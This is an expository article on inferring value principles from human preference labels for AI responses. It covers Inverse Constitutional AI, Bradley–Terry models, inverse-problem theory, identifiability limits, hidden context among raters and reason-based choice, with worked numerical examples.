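# Non-uniqueness and uncertainty when inferring value principles from human preference labels

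## What does it mean to infer principles from preference labels?

Inferring principles from preference labels means working backwards from people's choices between AI responses to general rules, in plain language, that would account for those choices. In one example, a user writes "Can you help me?" One response agrees grudgingly and adds "don't expect me to jump through hoops for you". The other reads "Of course! How can I assist you?", and the dataset marks it as the better of the two. "Select the more polite response", "select the shorter response" and "select the response that asks a question" all explain this label equally well. A person following any of these rules would have made the same choice, and the dataset doesn't record which rule, if any, the person used.

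In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) built this pair to follow the rule "select polite over impolite answers", so there is a correct principle to infer, unlike with ordinary data.

### Labels, scores and constitutions

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person, called the rater, judged to be better. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) divides the process that produces a label into three stages. Someone writes a prompt, one or more language models (the systems behind chatbots) generate the candidate responses, and a rater picks one.

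Developers use such labels to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a score, and then adjust the language model until its responses score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. People also use labels to evaluate models. The public site Chatbot Arena, for example, ranks models by which responses its visitors prefer. In both uses, whatever the raters rewarded, knowingly or not, affects the result. Findeis and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters sometimes favoured assertive answers over truthful ones, and a model trained on such labels may learn to be assertive.

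The usual bridge from labels to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,A)$ for the score of response $A$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a rater prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of 3 to about 95%. The model therefore allows for inconsistent labels, since a response with a lead of 1 still loses about 27% of the time. Fitting a reward model means choosing $r$ to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible.

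A reward model can predict labels well without showing why one response wins. Movva and colleagues replaced its opaque score with readable features. Their method finds recurring differences between paired responses, uses a language model to describe each difference in words, and estimates its effect on the label with a logistic regression, which has the same $\sigma$ form as Bradley–Terry. In the Chatbot Arena data, refusing the user's request lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points after controlling for length. Across datasets, the readable features achieved on average 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance.

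Other methods are meant to produce rules that a person or a model could follow. A principle is a plain-language rule for choosing between two responses, such as "select the more detailed response", and a constitution is a list of principles. The term "constitution" comes from Constitutional AI, a training method that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022, in which people write the principles and a language model gives feedback based on them. Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) infers principles from feedback.

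### The ICAI problem and its algorithm

Findeis and colleagues state the problem as a search for

$$\hat c\in\arg\max_{c\,:\,|c|\le n}\ \mathrm{agreement}\big(p_o,\;p_M(c)\big).$$

Here $p_o$ is the set of original labels, $c$ is a candidate constitution with at most $n$ principles, and $p_M(c)$ is the set of labels that a language model $M$ produces for the same pairs when given $c$ as instructions. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the two sets of labels match. The formula doesn't include the raters' reasons, so a constitution that reproduces their choices scores well whether or not its principles match those reasons.

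Trying every possible list of sentences is out of the question, so the algorithm takes a shortcut in five steps.

1. Generate. A language model, the discoverer, reads one labelled pair at a time and proposes short rules that might explain the choice. By default it receives two prompts, one of them slanted towards bad traits ("select the response that" does something undesirable), because a single prompt seldom produced rules of both kinds.
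2. Cluster. An embedding model turns each rule into a list of numbers, in such a way that similar sentences lie close together, and a standard algorithm sorts the rules into $k$ groups.
3. Subsample. The algorithm keeps one rule from each group, at random.
4. Test. A language model in the role of annotator applies every remaining rule to every pair and returns a vote: first response, second response or not applicable.
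5. Filter. The algorithm drops rules that do not help to reproduce the labels, along with rules that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top $n$.

A language model then receives the finished constitution and predicts a label for each pair. The share it gets right is the reconstruction accuracy. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "executor" for whatever turns the constitution into one predicted label. The executor can be a language model or something simpler, such as a majority vote among the principles.

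The labels affect which principles are chosen mainly through testing and filtering (steps 4 and 5). When Findeis and colleagues replaced these steps with a random draw from the candidates, accuracy fell sharply on every dataset they tried, in one case from 87% to 52%.

The formula scores whole constitutions, but the filter in the five steps scores principles one at a time, so two versions of the same idea can both rank near the top and take up two places. An optional extra round of clustering guards against this. Clifford and colleagues instead built their lists one principle at a time, adding whichever principle most improved the majority vote on the training labels.

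Even a single principle can be scored in more than one way. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a related method that divides a principle's correct predictions by the number of pairs to which it applies, plus a small smoothing term. Suppose one principle is right on 18 of 20 relevant pairs and another on 60 of 100. ICAI's net count ranks the broader principle higher, 20 to 16, while the other method ranks the narrower one well ahead, at about 90% to 60%.

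Filtering cannot repair a poor set of candidates either. In *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, Henneking and Beger (2025) found that ICAI often proposed rules that fitted only the pair they came from, such as one about engaging with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. They changed the prompt to ask for more general rules and took the rule nearest the centre of each cluster instead of a random one. Kostolansky's (2024) master's thesis, *Inverse Constitutional AI*, arrived at the same name independently. It tried the reverse order, first grouping the labelled pairs and then writing principles for each group. The groups formed around conversation topics rather than preferences, and the method failed to extract a constitution.

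### How well the recovered principles reproduce the labels

For their first test, Findeis and colleagues made three synthetic datasets from known principles. Each had 30 pairs, ten for each of three principles. The first dataset used principles on which neither people nor models should favour either side: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. The second favoured truthful, helpful and polite answers. The third used the same pairs as the second, with every label flipped.

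The experiment on human judgments used AlpacaEval, a dataset of 648 response pairs, each labelled by four raters. It used the majority labels, with 65 pairs for finding a constitution and another 65 for testing it, and was repeated with all labels flipped. The baseline in both tests is the same language model, asked to choose the better response without a constitution.

| Dataset | Model predicting the labels | Accuracy without constitution | Accuracy with constitution |
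|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, cats and colours | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 38% | 87% |
| Synthetic, truthful, helpful, polite | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100% | 92% |
| Synthetic, flipped | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0% | 84% |
| AlpacaEval, original labels | GPT-4o | 73% | 68% |
| AlpacaEval, original labels | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 65% | 67% |
| AlpacaEval, flipped labels | GPT-4o | 27% | 66% |
| AlpacaEval, flipped labels | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36% | 39% |

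All figures are averages over six runs. The synthetic scores come from the same 30 pairs used to generate the constitutions, so they show that the method can compress a dataset but not that it can predict new choices.

Accuracy figures are also weaker evidence about the wording of the principles than they look. In the cats-and-colours set, the best run reproduced 29 of 30 labels, so it got at most one colour pair wrong. Findeis and colleagues describe the colour rule as preferring green to blue, yet two of the five principles in that run's constitution favour blue and none favours green. Either the labels favoured blue and the description reverses the rule, or the model's predictions did not follow the constitution. The median run's constitution also favours blue, so an error in the description seems more likely. The accuracy figure alone would not have revealed the discrepancy.

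AlpacaEval's original labels can show little about whether the constitution works, because GPT-4o's training has already given it much the same preferences, and it does slightly better without a constitution. The flipped labels are a harder test. A constitution inferred from 65 of them raised GPT-4o's agreement with the flipped labels on unseen pairs from 27% to 66%, which shows that it captured information from those 65 labels. With 324 pairs for finding the constitution and 324 for testing, the gain was smaller but still large, from 34% to 61%.

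It is less clear what the five principles contributed. Reversing GPT-4o's ordinary choices matches 72% of the flipped labels, more than the constitution did. "Do the opposite of what you would normally do" therefore explains those labels better than the five principles do. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few contrary principles may cause the model to adopt an "opposite persona" and reverse its choices even on pairs that no principle covers.

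Inverse Constitutional AI also tests its method, ICAI, on two groups of raters from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from many countries. One group's data consisted of 30 pairs in which the raters had preferred a response by the model Mistral-7b. That group's own constitution, which favored concise answers, reproduced 77% of the group's labels, while the other group's constitution reproduced 50%. This is good evidence that constitutions pick up differences between datasets, but poor evidence about why the group liked those answers. Mistral-7b wrote the preferred response in every pair, so a principle describing any stylistic habit peculiar to that model would also have reproduced the labels well.

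Later work has not improved reconstruction accuracy much. On a harmlessness dataset, Henneking and Beger measured 60.65% for the original algorithm and 60.75% for their most elaborate revision. A deliberately irrelevant constitution they tested, with principles such as preferring cats to dogs, scored 56.6%. The principles may therefore account for only about four points of a 60% accuracy. Clifford and colleagues averaged over three datasets and six language models, most of them small or dated, and found 64.5% with ICAI's principles and 65.5% with refined ones. Stronger models may do better, but probably no model could predict some of the remaining third of the labels, because raters are inconsistent.

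### An inverse problem, and Hadamard's conditions

Mathematicians have a general name for tasks of this shape. A forward problem runs from causes to effects and an inverse problem from effects back to causes, in the plain definition of *Lecture note on inverse problems and reconstruction methods* (2024). Medical imaging is the standard example. A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many directions, detectors record how much each beam has weakened, and a computer has to recover the densities of the tissue along the way. Bednarski and Roith (2025), in *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems*, write the general case as

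$$f^{\delta}=\mathcal{A}u+\varepsilon,$$

where $u$ is the unknown, $\mathcal{A}$ the forward process, $\varepsilon$ the noise and $f^{\delta}$ the noisy data.

For preference labels, $u$ is a set of principles and $f^{\delta}$ is the list of labels. The forward map $\mathcal{A}$ turns the principles into predicted labels by having an annotator model vote on each pair according to each principle, then combining the votes. The noise includes raters' mistakes and every consideration that influenced them but is missing from the principles. The field's questions still apply here, but its theorems do not carry over directly, because a list of sentences is not a vector and the forward map is not linear.

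At the start of the twentieth century, the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard defined a problem as well-posed if it has a solution (existence), has only one (uniqueness), and has a solution that depends continuously on the data (stability). Otherwise, it is ill-posed. *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems* (Schönlieb and Shumaylov, 2025) illustrates each failure with systems of equations. With more equations than unknowns, a little noise can make the equations contradict each other, leaving no exact solution. With more unknowns than equations, there may be infinitely many solutions. And a system can have exactly one solution that is useless in practice, because the inversion turns tiny errors in the data into large errors in the answer.

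CT scanning routinely involves solving an ill-posed problem, contrary to Hadamard's view that every mathematical problem corresponding to a physical or technological one must be well-posed (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Ill posed problems*). Practitioners get usable answers to ill-posed problems by adding assumptions. According to *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* (Almasy, 2009), enlarging or shrinking the set of permitted solutions can often ensure that a solution exists and is unique, but restoring stability requires prior information about the solution, for instance that it is smooth.

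### One hundred comparisons

An invented dataset of 100 labelled pairs illustrates the three conditions for principles. There are three candidate principles: D, "select the more detailed response"; W, "select the longer response"; and H, "select the more honest response". Detailed answers tend to be long, so D and W select the same response in 90 pairs, and the label matches that choice in 63 of them. In the other 10 pairs, D and W select different responses, and the label matches D's choice in 7. The two responses in each pair are equally honest, so H doesn't select either one in any pair.

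| Pairs | Number | Labels matching D | Labels matching W | Votes by H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and W vote alike | 90 | 63 | 63 | 0 |
| D and W conflict | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 66 | 0 |

ICAI's filter would give D a net score of 40 (70 right, 30 wrong) and W a net score of 32. It would discard H, which applies to no pair. With $n=1$, the constitution would contain only D.

Existence fails here if it requires principles that reproduce every label. On 27 pairs the label goes against both D and W, so no way of combining their votes that follows them when they agree can reproduce those labels. A perfect match is also impossible in real data when two raters label the same pair differently, because no fixed rule about the responses can match both. The ICAI formula requires only the best match, which always exists because agreement on 100 pairs can take only 101 values, and one of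 them must be the highest that any constitution reaches. But the formula sets no minimum level of agreement, so the best available constitution may still explain the labels poorly.

Here too, the labels don't determine a unique constitution. A constitution containing only D and one containing both D and H make the same predictions on all 100 pairs, but only the second would give a model trained to follow it an instruction about honesty. D and W differ in score only because of the 10 pairs on which they conflict. If the dataset had contained only the other 90, both would have scored 63.

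Ties are hard to avoid with realistic numbers of candidate principles. There are about 75 million ways to choose a list of five principles from 100 candidates, but only 66 possible scores on 65 training pairs, so more than a million lists must have the same score. That score may not be the highest, but Findeis and colleagues warn that quite different constitutions may perform equally well.

The idea of stability needs some adapting here, because neither labels nor principles vary continuously. A label picks one response or the other, and no principle lies halfway between "more detailed" and "longer". Bednarski and Roith encounter a milder version of this problem in numerical work. When a linear problem has finitely many unknowns, its solution (where one exists) always depends continuously on the data in the formal sense, but the problem can be so ill-conditioned that imperceptible noise in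 the data ruins the reconstruction. It is therefore useful to treat stability as a matter of degree and ask how few labels have to change before the inferred principles do.

In the example, it takes three changed labels to change the principle that ICAI returns. Suppose the rater had chosen the other response in three of the seven conflict pairs where the label matched D. D would then match 67 labels and W would match 69, giving net scores of 34 and 38. ICAI with $n=1$ would return "select the longer response" instead of "select the more detailed response", even though 97 of the 100 labels are unchanged.

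## What can preference labels not reveal, however many there are?

More labels would make the ranking of principles in the invented dataset of 100 comparisons less sensitive to a few changed labels. With 10,000 pairs in the same proportions, it would take 201 changed labels instead of three to move "select the longer response" (W) ahead of "select the more detailed response" (D). But "select the more honest response" (H) would still have no votes, so nobody could learn from the 10,000 labels whether the raters care about honesty.

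Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if, under the stated model, unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. The raters' concern for honesty is not identifiable here, and neither are several other things people hope to learn from preference labels, though the reasons differ.

### Principles that never vote

Let an annotator model apply every candidate principle to every pair, and write the votes in a table $V$ with one row per pair and one column per principle: 1 for the first response, −1 for the second, 0 for not applicable. Each principle has a weight, and $w$ is the list of weights. If the weighted votes add up to the first response's lead in score, the Bradley–Terry model gives

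$$P(\text{first response preferred in pair } i)=\sigma\big((Vw)_i\big).$$

The weights $w$ affect the labels only through the product $Vw$. If $u$ is a null direction of $V$, meaning a nonzero change to the weights for which $Vu=0$, then $V(w+u)=Vw$. Every label then has the same probability under $w$ and $w+u$, so no number of labels can distinguish them.

In the 100 comparisons, when the more detailed response is also the longer one, raters choose it 70% of the time (63 of 90), so the best-fitting weights satisfy $w_D+w_W=\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.85$. When the more detailed response is the shorter one, they also choose it 70% of the time (7 of 10), so $w_D-w_W\approx 0.85$. Detail therefore gets a weight of 0.85 and length gets zero. H's column contains only zeros, which makes $u=(0,0,1)$ a null direction, so $w_H$ can take any value without changing the fit. The labels fit equally well with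 a weight of 5, which would mean raters choose an honest response over an otherwise equal dishonest one 99.3% of the time, and with a weight of −5, which would mean they choose the dishonest one just as often.

Without the ten conflict pairs, D and W would have identical columns, and $u=(1,-1,0)$ would be a null direction too. The labels would determine only the sum of the two weights. Detail could have all the weight, length could have all of it, or detail could have a weight of 5 and length −4.15, which would mean the raters dislike length. If a program prints a single answer in this situation, that answer comes from its prior assumptions.

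"Unlimited data" means unlimited labels on the same kind of pairs. Pairs with one honest and one dishonest response would give H votes and remove the null direction. What labels can reveal therefore depends heavily on the process that produced the responses.

### What a dataset can measure

The method of Movva and colleagues, WIMHF for short, examines the responses separately from the labels. Its three steps are as follows.

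1. The method subtracts one response's embedding (its list of numbers) from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features, then finds 32 features in these differences. About four are active in a typical pair.
2. For each feature, a language model reads five pairs in which it is strongly active and describes the difference in a phrase, such as "uses emojis". Another language model applies the phrase to 300 other pairs. If its verdicts don't correlate with the feature's actual values, the method drops the feature.
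3. The logistic regression relates the remaining features to the label, holding the difference in length constant.

The first two steps don't use the labels. They identify what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the ways in which paired responses differ and that labels could therefore tell us about. The third step identifies expressed preferences, the features that predict the label.

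If a principle votes on half the pairs and matches the label in 50% of those, that is evidence that the raters, taken together, don't care about it. H casts no votes, so the labels give no evidence about whether the raters care about it. ICAI's filter discards both kinds of principle, so a reader who finds no mention of honesty in the finished constitution can't tell whether the raters didn't care about it or the principle had no votes.

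What preference labels can reveal depends on the responses being compared, as two datasets show. Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. For PRISM, 21 language models wrote the responses, with settings that made their wording more random. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses at a time and was prompted for "diverse values". Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's paired responses differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with a topic such as abortion, while Community Alignment's differ in substance, such as whether they recommend eco-friendly options or offer concrete steps instead of advice about mindset. Principles inferred from PRISM alone could therefore reveal a good deal about raters' attitudes to refusals but little about the values the conversations were meant to bring out.

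WIMHF can miss ways in which responses differ, so a feature's absence from its list does not prove that the responses never differ in that respect. Its predictive results give some idea of how much it misses. Movva and colleagues measured prediction by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random pair in which the first response won above a random pair in which the second won. Guessing scores 0.5. The readable features averaged 0.672, against 0.766 for a reward model. They kept 84% of the embeddings' improvement over chance, which puts the embeddings at roughly 0.70, so most of the shortfall comes from the embeddings rather than from the step that turns them into features. Embeddings also probably don't capture whether an answer is correct, which is one reason Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively right answers. Accuracy could therefore vary a great deal between paired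 responses without appearing among the 32 features.

### Scores that shift and principles that mix

Suppose that the responses do vary in every respect that matters. Some changes to the scores still cancel out. Add to every score an amount $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt and not on the response:

$$\big(r(x,A)+c(x)\big)-\big(r(x,B)+c(x)\big)=r(x,A)-r(x,B).$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability of either label. The labels can therefore show that a rater thought one answer to a medical question was better than the other, but not whether the rater thought both were excellent or both were dangerous.

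Principles can also trade places with mixtures of themselves. Replace D and W with two others: B, "select the response that is both longer and more detailed", and C, "if the longer response is the less detailed one, select the more detailed". B votes on the 90 pairs where D and W agree and C on the ten where they conflict. On every pair, D's vote equals B's plus C's, and W's vote equals B's minus C's. Hence

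$$w_D D+w_W W=(w_D+w_W)\,B+(w_D-w_W)\,C.$$

The fitted weights of 0.85 for D and zero for W become 0.85 each for B and C. In the first constitution, detail matters and length doesn't, while the second has two equally important principles that both mention length. Yet the two constitutions predict the same label with the same probability on any pair where D and W both vote. H's weight, however, would make a large difference to the prediction for any pair with one honest and one dishonest response.

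Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, gave ambiguities of this kind a general treatment. They model a source of data as a function $f$ that takes a reward function $R$ and returns the data that $R$ would generate without limit. Two reward functions belong to the same class if $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$. The classes divide up the space of all reward functions, and data from that source can at best identify the right class, never the right member. (Whether that does any harm depends on whether the members lead to different results in the intended use.)

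They worked out the classes for comparisons between trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, and found that noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones. A judge who never errs reveals only the order of the options, so doubling every reward would leave the labels the same. If the judge errs more often when two options are close in value, the frequency of the errors also shows how far apart the options are. With unlimited noisy comparisons of all possible trajectory fragments, the reward is undetermined only for transitions that cannot occur.

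That positive result requires comparisons with few restrictions, in which a judge may even compare a single step with no step. Chatbot raters compare only responses to the same prompt, so the result doesn't apply to their labels, and $c(x)$ remains unknown.

Skalse and colleagues also stress that the result depends on the exact form of the noise. Under Bradley–Terry, win rates of 73% and 95% correspond to leads of 1 and 3. If the noise follows a bell curve instead, as in the older Thurstone–Mosteller model, the second lead is only 2.7 times the first. Data could in principle show which curve is right, but this would take thousands of labels on one pair because the predictions are so close. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, and the bell curve predicts 89%. A claim that raters care three times as much about one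 thing as another therefore depends partly on the modeller's choice of curve.

### Values or mistakes

In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, responses that express uncertainty or deflect have a predicted win rate 14 percentage points lower. Perhaps the raters like directness for its own sake, or perhaps they want true answers and take confidence as a sign of truth, which it often isn't. Both kinds of rater would give the same labels, but a model that learned to select the more confident response would serve raters who like directness and mislead those who want true answers.

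Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can never settle such questions. They divide a person into two parts. The reward $R$ represents what the person wants, and the planner $p$ is everything that turns those wants into actions, including biases and mistakes. Together they produce the policy $\pi=p(R)$, which determines what the person does in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that an observer knows $\pi$ perfectly, which is more than any number of preference labels could provide, and ask which pairs $(p,R)$ could have produced it.

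For every reward, there is a planner that fits the labels. A rater who always selects the polite response may want politeness and choose well, or want rudeness and always choose as badly as possible. The rater may also want nothing and select polite responses by reflex. In general, any pair $(p,R)$ produces the same behaviour as $(-p,-R)$, because the planner $-p$ treats every reward as $p$ would treat its opposite, so the two minus signs cancel.

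Choosing the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor recommends, doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and this fails for two reasons. First, turning a pair into its mirror image takes only a few extra symbols, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish a person's wants from their exact opposite. Second, the trivial explanations are about as short as an explanation can be. Any pair that fits can be run to generate $\pi$, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest one for $\pi$, and turning $\pi$ into "wants exactly what he does" adds only a line or two. A sensible account of a person needs more information, such as how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, and that the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine.

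Armstrong and Mindermann proved the steps about mirror images and trivial explanations, assuming that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Without that assumption, a contrived language could give the sensible account a one-character name. They conjecture, but did not prove, that the sensible account is always longer. As evidence, they cite that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, that even the same person's view varies between occasions, and that philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple recipe. The mirror image is a serious problem even if the conjecture is false.

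*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, notes that if two scientific theories always make the same predictions, data will never change their relative probability, and both are equally useful for prediction. But people infer wants in order to act on them, so the choice between explanations matters even when their predictions are identical. An assistant that inferred $-R$ when the user's reward was $R$ would still predict everything the user did, but it would work against the user.

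A better reply is that people constantly infer what others want and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and did not come from observation. These assumptions concern which wants are likely and what behaviour is roughly sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann are not pessimistic about giving a machine some of them and inferring the rest from data.

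The Bradley–Terry model already includes an assumption about the planner, the process that turns raters' values into choices. It assumes that raters choose better responses more often than worse ones, which rules out the mirror-image explanation that they hold the opposite values and choose what they like least. But it allows only for random error, so if raters systematically mistake confidence for truth, the model treats confidence as something they value. A constitution that reproduces the labels describes only the policy, meaning which responses raters select, and calling its principles the raters' values adds a claim about the planner.

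Movva and colleagues found a case where that added claim would probably have been wrong. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowers a response's predicted win rate by 34 percentage points. There are two reasons to doubt that this reflects hostility to environmental concerns. Of the raters, 75% place themselves in the political centre or on the left, and a look at the examples suggested that sustainability had nothing to do with what the users had asked. The political figure is weak evidence, since a centrist may well be tired of the subject, but the examples are more convincing. If sustainability comes up only where it is off topic, then "avoid talk of sustainability" and "keep to the question" favour the same responses, just as D and W did before the ten conflict pairs. A reward model could easily learn the wrong principle and penalize sustainability advice that a user had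 asked for.

### Many raters behind one set of labels

So far we have treated the raters as one person. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the data the model receives. The obvious example is the rater's identity, and others are the rater's mood and understanding of the instructions.

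In their illustration, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, and most of its users come from well-off families. Users say whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Most don't, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, which seriously harms the few who need it.

The labels don't record how much each user gains or loses. Suppose 80% of users are well off and each lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20%, who are poorer students, each gain 10. Mentioning the grant brings an average gain of 1.2 units, yet 80% of the labels go against it. If the poorer students gained only 1 unit each, the average would be a loss of 0.6 units, but the labels would be exactly the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that, for any algorithm given unlimited comparisons of every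 pair of alternatives, there is some population for which its ranking differs from the ranking by average benefit.

What does a reward model learn from such a mixture? The answer is a voting rule known as the Borda count, under which an alternative's standing is its average chance of beating the others:

$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}P(a\succ b).$$

Here $\mathcal A$ is the set of alternatives. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry model ranks alternatives in this order if it is trained on all pairs equally often and its scores are unconstrained. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C always, for an average of 70%, so the model ranks B first even though a majority prefers A to B. Without C, the model would rank A first. So the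 principles inferred from pooled labels can depend on which alternatives are in the dataset, even ones that no rater likes best.

Pooling can also hide strong opinions. If half the raters choose the more informal response 90% of the time and the other half avoid it 90% of the time, informality wins 50% of its comparisons, just as it would if nobody cared about it. Something similar can happen when developers mix datasets. An informal tone is a clear advantage in the Chatbot Arena data, but Movva and colleagues found that in PRISM it is the largest disadvantage of all the features they compared across datasets.

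Recording who gave each label removes part of the problem. Community Alignment has such records, and Movva and colleagues used them to estimate each feature's effect separately for each rater. Raters disagreed most about format. Writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers a response's predicted win rate by 48 percentage points overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs. "Select the response with bullet points" would therefore summarize the labels well but be bad advice for those raters. The 18% figure depends partly on the assumption that the effects follow a bell curve across raters. Without the records, the researchers could not have made this estimate, because the same labels could also have come from raters who all mildly prefer lists.

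Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to detect hidden context without records of it. Their method gives each response a distribution of possible scores instead of a single score, and estimates how much of the variation in scores the response itself accounts for. HH-RLHF was a good test because some of its raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The estimated share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the two together, so the method detected that something was missing from the combined data. A second version, which assumed a different shape for the distribution, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The share drops for the combined labels in both versions, but its level depends so much on the assumed shape that a single figure means little. A low figure also doesn't show what the hidden context is.

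The missing context made a reward model more likely to prefer harmful responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and paired each with a safe and a harmful response. A reward model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels scored the harmful response higher for 25% of the prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels. Optimizing for the low end of each response's range of possible scores, instead of a single score, reduced the rate from 25% to 13%.

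### The same choices for different reasons

Even if a rater is perfectly consistent and makes no mistakes, the labels may not reveal the rater's reasons. In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, Dietrich and List (2016) explain a choice by which properties the person attends to in the situation and how the person ranks bundles of those properties. They call the combination a reasons structure. A property may belong to the option alone ("short"), to the option in relation to the others on offer ("shortest"), or to the situation alone.

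Different sets of reasons can produce the same choices, and comparing options only two at a time makes them harder to tell apart. In an example that the economist Amartya Sen made famous, a polite dinner guest never takes the largest piece of cake on offer. Given two pieces, this guest takes the smaller, and so does a guest who just likes small pieces. As Dietrich and List (2017) explain in *What Matters and How it Matters*, the difference shows only when there is a third piece, because the polite guest could then take either the small or the medium piece, while the other guest would still take the small one.

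Each preference label, as defined here, compares two responses, so "avoid the longest response" and "select the shortest response" explain exactly the same labels, however many there are. The rules differ when a model writes its own answers and can choose from a vast number of possible responses. The first then rules out almost nothing, while the second requires a one-word reply. Community Alignment presents four responses at a time, so it could distinguish the two rules, provided the analyst doesn't split each set of four into pairs.

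Choices do rule out some explanations. Dietrich and List start with a list of properties that an explanation may use, and show that some lists cannot explain some patterns of choices. If a rater consistently prefers one of two responses that are alike in every listed property, the list is missing something. With preference labels, the discoverer's candidate principles serve as this list. A list can also be too broad. Once it includes properties such as "being this response in this comparison", it can explain any choices, so the explanation is worthless. Inverse Constitutional AI's rule about hot sauce is close to being a property of this kind.

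Dietrich and List suggest preferring, among the explanations that remain, those that are economical and that attribute to a person only motives that make a difference to the choices. They also recommend other kinds of evidence, such as what people say about their reasons. Economy is a preference of the person doing the explaining, and a theorem in their second paper shows that it may do little to narrow down the explanations. For any theory in which different properties matter in different contexts, there is another that gives the same verdicts and in which the same properties matter everywhere, though it may have to use properties that refer to the context.

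Suppose one rater looks for caution in medical conversations and directness in all others, while another always looks for a degree of caution that suits the stakes. If medical questions are the only high-stakes ones in the dataset, the two raters give identical labels. Philosophers have argued about whether there is any real difference between moral theories that agree on every verdict in this way. Some, such as Jamie Dreier, think the difference matters little. Dietrich and List reply that it should matter to anyone who cares why an act is right. The difference between the two raters also matters in practice, because when a user asks whether to plead guilty, the first wants a direct answer and the second wants a cautious one.

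## Does the wording of a principle determine which response it favours?

The forward map from principles to labels includes a language model that interprets phrases such as "more detailed", and another model may interpret them differently. This makes the map less certain than the one in CT scanning, where physicists know how much a given arrangement of tissue weakens an X-ray beam and only the tissue is unknown.

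In the invented 100 comparisons, "select the more detailed response" (D) matched 70 labels and "select the longer response" (W) matched 66. Suppose a second annotator model treats a response as more detailed if it covers more points, and so, when applying D, picks the longer response in five of the seven conflict pairs where D had matched the label. D then matches only 65 labels, and Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) with $n=1$ returns W, even though the labels and the wording of both principles are unchanged.

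### Discoverer, annotator and executor

Clifford and colleagues separate the roles of discoverer, annotator model and executor to show where such choices enter. Different discoverers can propose very different principles for the same labels, and different annotator models can vote differently on the same principle. The executor introduces further choices, whether it works from the votes or directly from the constitution's text.

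The experiments used three datasets: AlpacaEval, with 520 training pairs and 128 test pairs, and Chatbot Arena and PRISM, each with 800 training pairs and 400 test pairs. Six models filled the language-model roles in turn: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1. Pairing each model with each dataset gave 18 configurations, each with a constitution of 30 principles. Longer constitutions helped little, and on Chatbot Arena they made results worse because weaker principles began to outvote better ones.

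Clifford and colleagues compared five executors.

- A language-model judge receives the user's prompt, both responses and the constitution, and names the better response.
- Majority vote counts the principles on each side.
- Priority vote ranks the principles by their accuracy on the training pairs and follows the first one that applies.
- A decision tree checks one principle's vote at a time, and each result leads either to another check or to a label. An algorithm learns the sequence of checks from the training pairs.
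- LightGBM, a standard program, adds up the outputs of many small trees.

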